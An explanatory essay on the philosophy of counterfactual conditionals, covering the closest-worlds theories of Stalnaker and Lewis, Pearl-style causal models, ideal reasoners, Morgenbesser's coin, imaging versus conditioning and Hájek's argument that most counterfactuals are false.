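# How ideal reasoners should evaluate counterfactuals, and what evidence about human reasoning can add

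## What is a counterfactual, and what would it be to evaluate one well?

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would have happened if something had been different. It has the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case", where A is called the antecedent and C the consequent. People use counterfactuals constantly. Lucas and Kemp, in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, give the examples of a doctor who wonders whether a patient would have survived without an experimental drug, and a parent who tells a child that she wouldn't have got hurt if she had been paying attention. Philosophers also use counterfactuals in theories of causation and rational choice. On a simple version of one theory of causation, Suzy's throw caused the window to shatter because the window would not have shattered if she hadn't thrown the rock. According to causal decision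 theory, an account of rational choice, an agent should pick the act that would most likely bring about good outcomes if she performed it. Someone who judges counterfactuals badly is therefore likely to blame the wrong people and make poor choices.

The name "counterfactual" is slightly misleading, since the antecedent need not be false. A doctor can reason that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he has now, and conclude that Jones probably did take arsenic. But most of the cases that interest philosophers and psychologists have false antecedents.

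To show what sets counterfactuals apart from other conditionals, philosophers usually turn to a pair of sentences about the murder of President Kennedy, which Khoo (2015), in *On Indicative and Subjunctive Conditionals*, gives in this form:

- If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have.

Anyone who knows that somebody shot Kennedy should accept the "didn't" sentence, which grammarians call an indicative conditional. The "hadn't" sentence is the counterfactual. If Oswald acted alone, then without him Kennedy would have left Dallas alive, so only someone who believes in a second gunman, ready to fire if Oswald failed, has a reason to accept the counterfactual. A well-informed person can therefore accept one sentence and reject the other, even though they concern the same event and use nearly the same words.

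### Why a truth table is no help

Introductory logic already has an "if", the material conditional, whose truth depends only on whether its two parts are true:

| A | C | "If A, C" as a material conditional |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

When the antecedent is false, only the bottom two rows apply, and both end in "true". So on this reading every counterfactual with a false antecedent is true. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem in 1947 with a piece of butter that nobody had heated (the example is described in the university handout *Counterfactual conditionals*, 2025). "If that butter had been heated to 150 °F, it would have melted" is true on this reading, but so is "if that butter had been heated to 150 °F, it would not have melted".

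Changing the entries in the truth table would not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) shows this with the example of Janis Joplin, a singer who died in 1970 and mocked consumerism in her songs. It is true that if she were alive today, she would metabolize food, but false that if she were alive today, she would drive a Mercedes-Benz. Both conditionals have a false antecedent and a false consequent, because Joplin is dead and neither metabolizes nor drives anything. A truth table gives the same value to every conditional whose antecedent and consequent are both false, so it cannot make one of these true and the other false.

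A few philosophers still defend the truth-table reading. Silva (2023), in *Subjunctive Conditionals Are Material*, lists the usual reasons for rejecting it: too many counterfactuals come out trivially true, the Oswald pair seems to need two kinds of conditional, and rival theories look better. He argues that the trivial truths are less damaging than they seem. Most people who work on the subject instead look for some connection between A and C that goes beyond their truth values.

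The connection between a counterfactual's antecedent and its consequent is hard to find because it depends on facts that the speaker leaves out. A match would have lit if someone had struck it, but only if it was dry and there was oxygen in the room. The reasoner has to keep those facts while giving up others, such as the fact that the match never lit. Goodman saw that it would be circular to tell her to keep whatever would still have been true if someone had struck the match, because that instruction itself relies on a counterfactual.

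### Three questions about one sentence

The normative question about counterfactuals is how a reasoner should evaluate them. The descriptive question is how people do evaluate them, and the linguistic question is what counterfactual sentences mean. These questions are easy to confuse because a person's verdict on a counterfactual looks like evidence about all three.

Lucas and Kemp mention a cat that falls into a pond and gets wet. If the cat had not got wet, would it have fallen in? The natural reply is "probably not", since falling into a pond reliably makes a cat wet. They want a descriptive psychological theory that captures this reasoning.

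The computer scientist Judea Pearl has an influential theory of how one should reason, and it implies the opposite. A reasoner who follows it imagines an outside intervention that keeps the cat dry but leaves everything earlier unchanged, so the cat still falls in. Lucas and Kemp concede that a defender of Pearl could dismiss the mismatch with ordinary judgment by arguing that his theory was about how to reason well.

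The linguistic answer may be different again, because the English sentence may express either claim. How people judge a counterfactual can also depend on the conversation in other ways. W. V. Quine imagined Julius Caesar in command during the Korean War. People discussing Caesar's brutality can say that he would have used the atom bomb, while people discussing his choice of weapons can say that he would have used catapults. Quine suspected that no fact about the world could settle which is right. David Lewis, one of the founders of the modern theory of counterfactuals, concluded instead that the context helps fix which possibilities the speaker means. Most theorists now accept some version of that idea, according to the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals*. If they are right, two people who disagree about Caesar may both be reasoning well about different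 claims.

A standard for judging conditionals doesn't require that they be true or false. Writers usually credit the Oswald pair to Ernest Adams, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, his own sentences, from 1970, were about whether Kennedy survived. They were "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, Kennedy would be alive today" and the indicative "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, Kennedy is alive today". Adams called the first justified and the second unjustified, rather than true or false, because he denied that conditionals have truth values. So he gave a sceptical answer to part of the linguistic question but could still help answer the normative one.

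### What makes a reasoner ideal

How a reasoner should evaluate counterfactuals depends partly on which reasoner we mean. Humans forget things and run out of time. Philosophers often set such limits aside and describe an ideal reasoner, but "ideal" covers several demands, and Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* gives a long list of them.

Some of the requirements on an ideal reasoner concern coherence. Her beliefs must not contradict one another, and her degrees of confidence must obey the laws of probability. If she is 70 per cent sure that Oswald acted alone, for example, she must be 30 per cent sure that he didn't. People can't meet even these requirements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites Christopher Cherniak's example of someone with only 140 logically independent beliefs who wants to check them for consistency. A truth table for those beliefs would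 have 2^140 rows, or about 1.4 × 10^42.

Another demand is unlimited computation. Dantas's *Logical Omnipotence and Two notions of Implicit Belief* quotes John Pollock's definition of an ideal reasoner as one "unconstrained by a finite memory or processing capacity". A third is logical omniscience, which means believing every logical truth and every logical consequence of one's beliefs.

Dantas shows that a reasoner with unlimited computation need not be logically omniscient. It could fill an endless memory by joining old beliefs together with "and" forever, and never arrive at most of the truths of logic. Coherence is harder to separate from omniscience, because the laws of probability require full confidence in every logical truth. Smithies, in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience*, argues that rationality demands this confidence and that our everyday criticisms of one another's reasoning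 support the demand. Other philosophers disagree. The dispute matters for counterfactuals because a reasoner who is certain of all logical truths will have difficulty supposing that one of them is false.

A standard that nobody can meet may seem pointless, and it can also be bad advice. Dantas gives the example of a reasoner who makes inferences instantly. If she can check the answers to a problem, she can solve it by guessing at random until a guess passes, but nobody whose inferences take time should use this method.

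Carr answers the charge of pointlessness by arguing that everyday standards of reasoning depend partly on convention and on which human limits a speaker holds fixed, whereas the ideal standard depends on neither. Suppose Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. Given that it is already 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. These two statements are compatible because they rest on the same ranking of outcomes and differ in which circumstances the speaker treats as fixed. Carr thinks ideal and everyday standards of reasoning are related in the same way. The ideal standard ranks states of belief without holding human limits fixed, and the everyday standard applies that ranking to the states people can reach. If so, a person who misses the ideal falls short of a standard that applies to her, even though trying to get as close to it as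 possible may not be her best policy.

None of these demands includes knowing all the facts, and Carr gives two reasons why. First, on one common view, rationality depends only on what is in the reasoner's head, and whether there was a second gunman in Dallas is a fact outside it. Second, the rule "believe every truth" is self-defeating. Suppose a proposition is true and a person is unsure of it. The rule requires her to believe the proposition and also to believe that she is unsure of it, since both are true. Once she believes the proposition, she is no longer unsure of it, so her belief that she is unsure is false.

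An ideal reasoner, with coherent beliefs and unlimited memory and computing time, can still be wrong about what would have happened if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy. If her evidence points to a conspiracy that never existed, she may reason well and still falsely conclude that someone else would have shot him.

### Choosing a supposition and evaluating it

Pilots who have just escaped an accident sometimes think they would not have begun the landing if they had understood the controller properly. The psychologist Ruth Byrne cites such cases to show how people use thoughts about the past to plan for the future. These pilots first pick a fact to imagine otherwise. They pick their own misunderstanding, though they could have picked the weather or their decision to become pilots. Then they work out what would have followed.

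A reasoner can choose a supposition badly but evaluate it well, or the reverse. A pilot who thinks about what would have happened if he had been born a century earlier may get every detail right and learn nothing about landing aircraft. Another pilot may pick the right mistake to think about but misjudge what avoiding it would have achieved.

Choosing a counterfactual and evaluating one also have different standards. How good a choice is depends on what the thinker wants from it. In research that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people who used counterfactuals to plan improvements persisted longer and did better at related tasks, while people who dwelt on how things could have been worse did not improve. An evaluation has to fit how the world works. Coherence and computing power clearly help with evaluation, but they give little guidance on which fact is worth imagining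 otherwise.

### Bacon, a smoke alarm and the neighbours

A causal model makes explicit what evaluating a counterfactual depends on. It consists of variables and equations. Each equation sets a variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors, which are variables that nothing in the model causes. In Lucas and Kemp's example, someone cooks bacon (B), the smoke sets off an alarm (S), and the alarm disturbs the neighbours (N). Each of these variables is either true or false.

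- B = U_B
- S = B and U_S
- N = S or U_N

The letters marked U are the background factors. U_B stands for whatever decides whether anyone cooks bacon, and it is true with probability 0.9. U_S stands for conditions, such as air currents, that let the smoke reach the alarm, and it is also true with probability 0.9. U_N stands for anything else that might disturb the neighbours, and it is true with probability 0.1. In this model, only bacon can set off the alarm, and the alarm always disturbs the neighbours. The equations are deterministic. When bacon fails to set off the alarm, it is because the air currents or other conditions kept the smoke away, and the probabilities measure how often such things happen.

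Suppose a visitor who knows the model but not what happened today notices that the alarm is silent. This observation is evidence about causes as well as effects. Perhaps nobody cooked bacon, or perhaps the smoke drifted off, so the visitor should now be less confident that anyone cooked bacon.

Suppose instead that the visitor disconnects the alarm. This is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside the model and cuts it off from its usual causes, so the equation for S no longer applies. The alarm is still silent, but its silence is no longer evidence about the bacon, because it would have been silent whatever was in the pan. The effects of an intervention still follow in the normal way, so the neighbours are likely to hear less noise that morning.

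For a counterfactual question, suppose that someone cooked bacon, the alarm went off and the neighbours were disturbed. Would anyone have cooked bacon if the alarm had not gone off? A reasoner who imagines an intervention will answer yes, because disabling the alarm does not affect the cooking. She cannot be certain whether the neighbours would still have been disturbed, because the alarm was enough to disturb them and she cannot tell whether U_N was also true. Even an ideal reasoner could give only a probability for this.

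A reasoner who imagines simply finding the alarm silent may conclude that probably nobody cooked. Inferring from a supposed event that its causes would also have been different is called backtracking. Pearl's three-step method for answering counterfactual questions never produces backtracking, because it always treats the supposition as an intervention. Lucas and Kemp designed their model to allow backtracking because people do it.

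The same contrast helps explain the Oswald pair, which Lucas and Kemp count among the successes of Pearl's theory. Someone who learns that Oswald didn't shoot, but knows that somebody killed Kennedy, should look for another killer. But imagining an intervention that stops Oswald from shooting leaves the rest of Dallas as it was, so if there was no second gunman, the intervention doesn't add one. The preferred reading is less obvious with the alarm. "If the alarm had not gone off" doesn't specify whether somebody pulled out the battery or nobody wanted bacon, and even a reasoner with unlimited computing power would have to decide which to suppose.

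## What does the closest-worlds theory ask of a reasoner?

Goodman's problem of which facts to keep is harder than it first looks. He started with the idea that a counterfactual is true when the antecedent, together with suitable facts and the laws of nature, implies the consequent. For an unstruck match, the suitable facts are that it is dry, well made and surrounded by oxygen. Under the laws of nature, such a match lights when it is struck, so this one would have lit if it had been struck.

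But the same law also supports an absurd conclusion, as Chateaubriand (2011) explains. The law implies that if someone strikes a well-made match in oxygen and it stays unlit, the match wasn't dry. This match did in fact stay unlit. A reasoner who keeps that fact and gives up the match's dryness can derive that if someone had struck the match, it would not have been dry. The match's dryness and its failure to light are each compatible with someone's having struck it, so logic and the laws of nature give no reason to keep one fact and drop the other.

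Goodman called the facts that a reasoner may keep "cotenable". A fact is cotenable with A unless it would have been false if A had been true. This rule excludes the match's failure to light, but it is circular, as Goodman recognized.

Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 proposed comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, instead of listing facts. On their theory, a reasoner considers the worlds where A is true that are otherwise most like the actual world, and checks whether C is true there. Striking the match would have lit it if worlds where it is struck while dry and lights are closer to ours than worlds where it is struck while damp and doesn't light. Goodman's question about which facts to keep therefore becomes a question about which worlds are most similar to ours.

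### One closest world or several?

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, started with an imaginary opinion survey that included the statement that the United States will use nuclear weapons if the Chinese enter the Vietnam conflict. Someone who reasons by truth table and is confident that China will stay out would tick "true" for that reason alone, which is a mistake. Agreeing with the statement doesn't require seeing a connection between the two events, because a person who thinks that America will use nuclear weapons whatever China does should also tick "true".

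Stalnaker took a better procedure, now known as the Ramsey test, from a remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. A reasoner adds the antecedent to her beliefs hypothetically, makes whatever changes she needs to stay consistent, and then considers whether the consequent is true. If she believes the two are connected, she adds the consequent along with the antecedent. If she already believed the consequent on other grounds, she keeps it. Ramsey had considered only people with no opinion about the antecedent, and Stalnaker extended the test to people who think it false.

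The Ramsey test is about what to believe. To get from there to what makes a conditional true, Stalnaker replaced the stock of hypothetical beliefs with a possible world. In his theory a selection function takes an antecedent and a starting world and picks out one world. "If A, C" is true in the starting world when C is true in the world that the function picks. The function has to meet four conditions:

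1. A is true in the world it picks for A.
2. It picks the "absurd world", where every statement is true, only if A is impossible.
3. If A is already true in the starting world, it picks the starting world.
4. If B is true in the world it picks for A, and A is true in the world it picks for B, it picks the same world for both.

The last two conditions ensure that the choices fit a single ranking of worlds by closeness, with the starting world first.

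Lewis's version is more permissive than Stalnaker's. It allows ties for the closest world, whereas Stalnaker's function has to pick a single one. In an article reprinted in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis counts a counterfactual as true if some world where A and C are both true is more similar to ours than any world where A is true and C is false. He also counts it as trivially true if A is true in no world under consideration. When there are closest A-worlds, C must be true in all of them.

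Quine's example of two composers, the French Bizet and the Italian Verdi, shows why ties between equally close worlds matter. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian? A world where both are Italian seems about as close to ours as a world where both are French. On Lewis's theory, it is then false that Bizet would have been Italian, and also false that he would not have been. On Stalnaker's theory, one of the two claims must be true, because Bizet either is or isn't Italian in the world that the function picks. Logicians call this principle conditional excluded middle.

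Stalnaker supports the principle by pointing to how people disagree about counterfactuals. Someone who rejects "if Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess" normally answers that if he were alive, we *would* be in it, as though one of the two conditionals had to be true. Stalnaker later added that a speaker's context may not settle which selection function she is using. In that case neither claim about Bizet is definitely true, but it is definitely true that one or the other holds.

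The use of "might" is evidence for Lewis's theory over Stalnaker's. Cariani (2019), in *Conditionals in Selection Semantics*, notes that "if Keith had played, Mick would have sung" seems to contradict "if Keith had played, Mick might not have sung". Lewis explains this by defining "might not" as the denial of "would". Stalnaker's truth conditions don't make the two sentences incompatible, so he had to treat "might" as a comment on what the speaker knows. Cariani calls this idea heroic and says few have accepted it.

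The disagreement affects how confident a reasoner should be in a counterfactual. Suppose nobody ever tosses a particular fair coin, and consider the claim that it would have landed heads if tossed. A follower of Lewis who regards the heads-worlds and tails-worlds as tied for closest should be certain that this claim is false. A follower of Stalnaker can give it a probability of one half, which seems more natural.

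Lewis also dropped the assumption that there is always a closest world. Suppose he had been over seven feet tall. A world where he is an inch over seven feet is closer to ours than one where he is two inches over, a world where he is half an inch over is closer still, and so on without end. His truth conditions still apply, because they only compare worlds with one another. But if worlds are ranked by how close his height is to his actual height, the truth conditions make it true, for no good reason, that he would have been less than a hundredth of an inch over seven feet. Alan Hájek (2025) objects more generally that ranking worlds by similarity makes implausibly specific counterfactuals true.

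### Which inferences are safe?

Stalnaker and Lewis agree on most of the logic of counterfactuals, which differs from the logic of the material conditional in three important ways.

First, adding to the antecedent can turn a true counterfactual into a false one. If someone had struck the match, it would have lit, but if someone had soaked it in water overnight and then struck it, it would not have lit. The match is dry in the closest worlds where someone strikes it, and the worlds where it has been soaked overnight are further away. Lewis pointed out that further additions can keep reversing the result. If Otto had come to the party, it would have been lively; if Otto and Anna had come, it would have been dreary; and if Waldo had come as well, it would have been lively again.

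Second, counterfactuals don't always chain. Stalnaker's example is J. Edgar Hoover, the anti-communist director of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist. If he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It doesn't follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would have been a traitor. In the closest worlds where Hoover is a communist, he is still an American, and his communism makes him a traitor only because he is American.

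Third, a counterfactual can be true when its contrapositive, which swaps and negates its two parts, is false. Stalnaker illustrates this with another survey item, an ordinary conditional about the future, because he gives such conditionals the same logic. A person may believe that if the United States halts the bombing, North Vietnam will not agree to negotiate, because the North Vietnamese also want American troops to leave. She would not conclude that if North Vietnam agrees to negotiate, the United States will not have halted the bombing. In the closest worlds where North Vietnam agrees, the United States has halted the bombing and made further concessions.

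A reasoner can still make some of these inferences. In *Sufficient Conditions for Counterfactual Transitivity and Antecedent Strengthening*, Haze shows that chaining is safe if every world relevant to the conclusion is also relevant to each premise. The Hoover argument fails this test because the worlds where he is Russian are relevant to the conclusion but not to the premise about treason. Adding to an antecedent is safe under the same kind of condition.

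Other inferences hold however one ranks the worlds:

- From "if A, C" and A, infer C. From "if A, C" and not-C, infer not-A.
- From "if A, B" and "if A, C", infer "if A, both B and C".
- From "if A, B" and "if A and B, C", infer "if A, C".
- From "if A, B" and "if A, C", infer "if A and B, C".
- If B would have been true given A, and A would have been true given B, then whatever would have been true given A would also have been true given B.

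The fourth of these is a safe way to add to an antecedent. Suppose that if Otto had come, the party would have been lively, and that if Otto had come, Waldo would have come too. Then Waldo is at the party in all the closest worlds where Otto is. These are therefore also the closest worlds where both are there, and the party is lively in all of them.

Stalnaker wrote that he meant this logic to explain the structure of a concept, not the use of an English word, and that he intended no recommendation. But a norm follows easily from it. If counterfactuals have these truth conditions, anyone who accepts the premises of a valid inference and rejects its conclusion has made at least one mistake, whatever the facts are. An ideal reasoner has coherent beliefs, so she never does this.

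### Nixon's button

A reasoner can follow all these rules and still reach false conclusions if she measures similarity badly. In a 1975 review of Lewis's book *Counterfactuals*, Kit Fine asked what would have happened if President Nixon had pressed the button that launches nuclear missiles. Surely there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where Nixon presses the button, a wire fails and no war follows is much more like ours than a world with a nuclear war. If closeness meant similarity in the ordinary sense, the theory would imply that pressing the button would have been harmless.

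Lewis replied in 1979 that counterfactuals depend on a special kind of similarity, for which he gave a ranking of priorities:

1. It matters most to avoid big miracles.
2. Next, maximise the region of space and time that matches our world perfectly.
3. Then avoid small miracles.
4. Approximate match in particular facts matters little or not at all.

A "miracle" here is an event that breaks the laws of *our* world, though not necessarily those of the world where it happens. A small miracle might be a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain, whereas a big one consists of many different violations in many places. Lewis assumed for this example that our laws are deterministic, so any world that shares our past and our laws also shares our future. He then compared four kinds of world where Nixon presses the button.

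| What happens | Miracles | Perfect match with our world |
|---|---|---|
| A small miracle makes Nixon press the button, and war follows | One small | The past, until shortly before he presses it |
| No law breaks, so the whole past is different | None | None |
| Nixon presses it after a small miracle, and another stops the signal | Two small | The past only |
| Nixon presses it after a small miracle, and a vast one stops the signal and removes every trace | One small, one big | The past and the future |

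The war-world comes out closest. The world with a different past never matches the actual world perfectly. Stopping the signal takes an extra miracle but doesn't restore a perfect match, because Nixon still remembers pressing the button, his fingerprint is still on it and light from the room is travelling into space. The extra miracle achieves only an approximate match, which adds almost nothing to closeness. Removing every trace would restore a perfect match, but it would take a big miracle.

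This ranking also explains why counterfactual reasoning usually holds the past fixed. A reasoner who follows it changes history as late as she can, with a small miracle, and then works out what follows under the laws. In the bacon example, she would imagine that the smoke alarm malfunctioned that morning and that somebody still cooked the bacon. The ranking therefore usually agrees with Pearl's interventions.

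Lewis said he arrived at his priorities by starting from counterfactuals he took to be clearly true or false and looking for a kind of similarity that would give those verdicts. The priorities therefore can't independently support the verdict about Nixon, though they can be tested on new cases.

Lewis's theory has done badly on some of those tests. His explanation requires that a small miracle be enough to leave our history but never enough to rejoin it. Elga's *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* argues that this is false of many ordinary irreversible processes, such as cooking. Suppose a cook cracks an egg into a hot pan at eight o'clock. Now suppose we take the state of the world at five past eight, with the cooked egg in the pan, change the positions of a few particles very slightly and run the laws backwards. The egg can uncook itself and jump back into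 its shell only if its particles are in exactly the right positions, so almost any small change prevents this. The result is a world where nobody cracked the egg but everything after five past eight is the same as in ours, and it takes only one small miracle. Lewis's ranking gives no clear reason to prefer a world that shares our past to this one, so it fails to support the obvious truth that if the cook had not cracked the egg, there would have been no cooked egg in the pan.

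Chancy laws cause another difficulty, because they would allow a freak series of events to stop Nixon's signal and remove every trace without breaking any law. Such a world would match our future perfectly without a big miracle. Lewis suggested counting such remarkable coincidences against similarity. Williams (2007), replying to objections by John Hawthorne, concludes that the case against Lewis's account of chancy worlds is strong, and proposes a different ranking that he thinks is closer to the spirit of the original.

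### Morgenbesser's coin

The best-known test of how the theory ranks worlds by closeness when outcomes depend on chance comes from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Loewenstein's *Morgenbesser's Coin* describes a version with a machine that fires a photon at two slits when someone presses a button. The coin lands heads if the photon enters the left slit and tails if it enters the right. The photon has a chance of exactly one half of entering each slit, and nothing earlier determines which one it enters. A gambler, Lucky, bets on tails. Susan then presses the button, and the coin lands heads. Lucky's bet has no effect on Susan or the machine. The question is whether Lucky would have won if he had bet on heads.

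Lewis's ranking doesn't support "yes", the answer most people give immediately. A world where Lucky bets on heads and the coin lands heads matches ours perfectly until the bet, and so does a world where he bets on heads and it lands tails. Neither needs a miracle after the bet, since the laws allow either result. The first three priorities therefore leave the two worlds tied, which makes "he would have won" false. Approximate match doesn't break the tie either. The coin lands the same way in the heads-world as in ours, while in the tails-world Lucky loses his bet, as he does in ours. Either fact could have the larger consequences; Jonathan Schaffer imagines that one of them might inspire Nixon to press the button.

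Lewis knew that approximate match seemed to matter in Morgenbesser's case but not in others, and he wrote that he "would like to know why".

The most popular repair is to count a later fact towards similarity only if the antecedent has no causal influence on it. Loewenstein attributes versions of this to Jonathan Bennett, Schaffer and Dorothy Edgington. A reasoner should then hold fixed how the coin lands, because Lucky's bet doesn't affect it, but let whether he wins vary, because his bet does affect that. The repair gives the popular answer, but it defines the similarity of worlds in terms of causation. This would make Lewis's account of causation circular, because he wanted to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals.

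Loewenstein argues that we should give up the popular answer instead. People usually reason that Lucky's bet made no difference to the coin, so the coin would still have landed heads. This would be right if the laws were deterministic. But if the coin toss is truly random, the bet's lack of influence implies only that the *chance* of heads would have been the same. If we go back to the moment of the bet, change it and let events unfold again, the coin may land either way. Loewenstein suspects that people get this wrong because everyday chances are usually so lopsided. If a basketball shot has a 99.9 per cent chance of going in, it would very likely still have gone in had some irrelevant detail been different, so the faulty principle almost always gives the right answer.

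Loewenstein's other argument compares the original case with one where Lucky presses the button instead of Susan. The result would then causally depend on what Lucky did, so under the repair a reasoner should not hold "heads" fixed. Schaffer defends the repair by arguing that we should expect effects to vary with their causes. But the chance of heads is one half whoever presses the button, so we have no reason to expect the result to vary here. She concludes that nothing justifies treating the two cases differently.

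She doesn't claim to have proved that Lucky might have lost, and people's confidence that he would have won is still some evidence that he would have. But her argument shows that a reasoner who accepts the popular answer must treat the actual result of a random process as carrying over to other worlds, and must explain why it carries over when the bet changes but not when a different person presses the button.

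Hindsight raises a related puzzle about counterfactuals inside other counterfactuals. In a talk titled *You should believe and desire what would be best*, Roth (2026) imagines someone who accepts a bet on a fair coin and loses, where nobody would have tossed the coin if he had refused. Looking back, he can truly say that he should have refused. Roth thinks that what a person should do can't depend on what he goes on to do, so this would still have been true if he had refused. This requires that if he had refused, it would have been true that he would have lost if he had accepted. Critics give this nested counterfactual a probability of one half, because nobody tosses the coin in a world where he refuses. Roth gives it a probability of 1. He compares a case where a friend could have vetoed the bet. We would agree that the friend could have prevented the loss, and Roth argues that this requires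 a nested counterfactual of the same kind. He points out that neither Stalnaker's theory nor Lewis's guarantees the result he wants.

### Conditioning and imaging

So far the reasoner has known what actually happened and has only had to work out what would have happened if things had been different, but usually she is unsure about both.

Suppose a doctor doesn't know whether a patient took a drug. The drug cures people with a certain gene and does nothing for anyone else, and nobody recovers without it. The doctor considers three possible worlds. In the first, which has probability 0.2, the patient has the gene, took the drug and recovered. In the second, which has probability 0.3, she lacks the gene, took the drug and stayed ill. In the third, which has probability 0.5, she has the gene but didn't take the drug, so she stayed ill. How likely is it that she would have recovered if she had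 taken the drug?

One method is conditioning, which is how a reasoner normally responds to new information. She rules out every world where the patient didn't take the drug and scales up the probabilities of the others so they add up to 1. The probability of recovery is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4.

The other method is imaging, which Lewis described in a 1976 article. The reasoner moves the probability of each world where the antecedent is false to the closest world where it is true. Suppose the world closest to the no-drug world is the one where the patient still has the gene, takes the drug and recovers. All of the no-drug world's 0.5 then moves there, so the probability of recovery is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.

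| World | At first | After conditioning | After imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene, drug, recovers | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| No gene, drug, stays ill | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Gene, no drug, stays ill | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning gives a lower number because it treats taking the drug as evidence about the gene. In this example everyone who lacks the gene took the drug, so learning that the patient took it makes it less likely that she has the gene. The doctor should reason this way if she finds an empty pill bottle suggesting the patient took the drug. But taking the drug doesn't change the patient's genes, so if the doctor wants to know whether it would have helped, she should use the probability that the patient has the gene, which is 0.7.

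Imaging also fits Stalnaker's truth conditions. "If she had taken the drug, she would have recovered" is true in the world where she took it and recovered, and false in the world where she took it and stayed ill. It is also true in the world where she didn't take it, because she recovers in the closest world where she did. The worlds where the counterfactual is true have a total probability of 0.7, which is also the probability of recovery after imaging on her taking the drug. Lewis proved that these two probabilities are always equal on Stalnaker's theory.

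If the no-drug world were equally close to both drug-worlds, Lewis's own truth conditions would give a strange result. "She would have recovered" and "She would not have recovered" would both be false in the no-drug world. The first would be true only in the drug-world where she recovered, and the second only in the one where she didn't, so their probabilities would be 0.2 and 0.3.

Edgington keeps the link with conditional probability but changes which probability the reasoner should use. As Hájek (2014) reports, she holds that people's confidence in a counterfactual usually matches how likely they think C was, given A, at an earlier time when A could still have happened, rather than their current degree of belief in C given A. This explains why people reject the counterfactual about Oswald, because shortly before the shooting it was very unlikely that someone else would shoot Kennedy if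 Oswald didn't.

### Why the probability of a conditional isn't a conditional probability

Evaluating conditionals would be simpler if the probability of "if A, C" were always the probability of C given A. Stalnaker explored this idea in *Probability and Conditionals*, and it is attractive for indicative conditionals. When someone has rolled a fair die, the probability of "if it landed on an even number, it landed on six" seems to be one third, which is also the probability of a six given an even number.

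Lewis proved in 1976 that this equation can't hold in general. Write A→C for the conditional and P(C | A) for the probability of C given A. The laws of probability allow us to split the probability of any statement according to whether C is true:

P(A→C) = P(A→C | C) × P(C) + P(A→C | not-C) × P(not-C)

Now suppose the equation holds for every reasonable state of belief, including the beliefs of someone who has just learned C, or has just learned not-C. For the person who has learned C, the probability of C given A is 1, so A→C must have a probability of 1. For the person who has learned not-C, the probability of C given A is 0, so A→C must have a probability of 0. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

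P(A→C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not-C) = P(C)

But P(A→C) was supposed to be P(C | A). So P(C | A) = P(C), which means that A is irrelevant to C. The argument works for any A and C as long as A is compatible with both C and not-C, so nothing would ever be evidence for anything else, apart from trivial exceptions. In the doctor's example, the probability of recovery given the drug, 0.4, would have to equal the overall probability of recovery, 0.2. Philosophers call this a triviality result because the equation P(A→C) = P(C | A) can hold only for people with trivially simple beliefs.

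The proof assumes that A→C expresses the same proposition before and after someone learns C. In *Stalnaker’s Thesis in Context*, Bacon (2014) rejects that assumption. He lets the proposition depend on which evidence is salient, and he constructs models with selection functions where a version of the equation holds without contradiction. He admits that few philosophers still thought such an approach could work, because earlier attempts either failed when one conditional contained another or didn't fit the standard semantics.

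The equation was never as attractive for counterfactuals, because a reasoner shouldn't treat the antecedent as new information. The doctor who uses imaging gives the counterfactual a probability of 0.7 without claiming that this equals the probability of recovery given the drug.

### Are most counterfactuals false?

If you had dropped a plate, it would have fallen. Hardly anyone would deny this. But if the laws of physics are chancy, there is a minute chance that the plate's particles would have moved in such a way as to carry it sideways across the room. Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, concludes that the plate would *not* definitely have fallen, and that the everyday claim is false. His argument goes like this:

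1. If you had dropped the plate, there would have been some chance of its not falling.
2. So if you had dropped it, it might not have fallen.
3. If it might not have fallen, then it is false that it would have fallen.

Nearly everything that happens involves chances like these, so nearly every counterfactual that people assert is false. *A Direct Argument from Counterfactual Skepticism to Future Skepticism* attributes to Hájek the principle that any non-zero chance of not-C, had A been the case, makes "if A, C" false.

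According to a summary on a philosophy blog, Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* (2007) argues that vagueness leads to the same conclusion. Suppose Bob takes a medicine that reacts badly with alcohol, and consider the claim that if he had drunk wine with dinner, he would have been ill. The antecedent doesn't specify which wine he drinks. It might have been de-alcoholised, and then he would have been fine. Hájek thinks the counterfactual is true only if Bob would have been ill however the details were filled in.

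Lewis has trouble resisting this argument because he accepts that "might not" contradicts "would". He could say that worlds where the plate flies sideways are less similar to ours than worlds where it falls, but they can share our past and obey our laws just as well. That is why he wanted to count remarkable coincidences against similarity. Otherwise, it is hard for him to deny that if there is a chance the plate would fly sideways, then it might.

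Stalnaker can reject the third step. On his view, "it might not have fallen" means only that, for all the speaker knows, it would not have fallen, which is compatible with its being true that it would have. A reply on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's website gives a similar account of "could", on which it can be true both that the plate could have flown sideways and that it would not have. These claims sound contradictory because they can't both have a chance of 1, so nobody could be in a position to be certain of both. If this is right, Hájek mistakes the impossibility of being certain of both statements for the impossibility of both being true.

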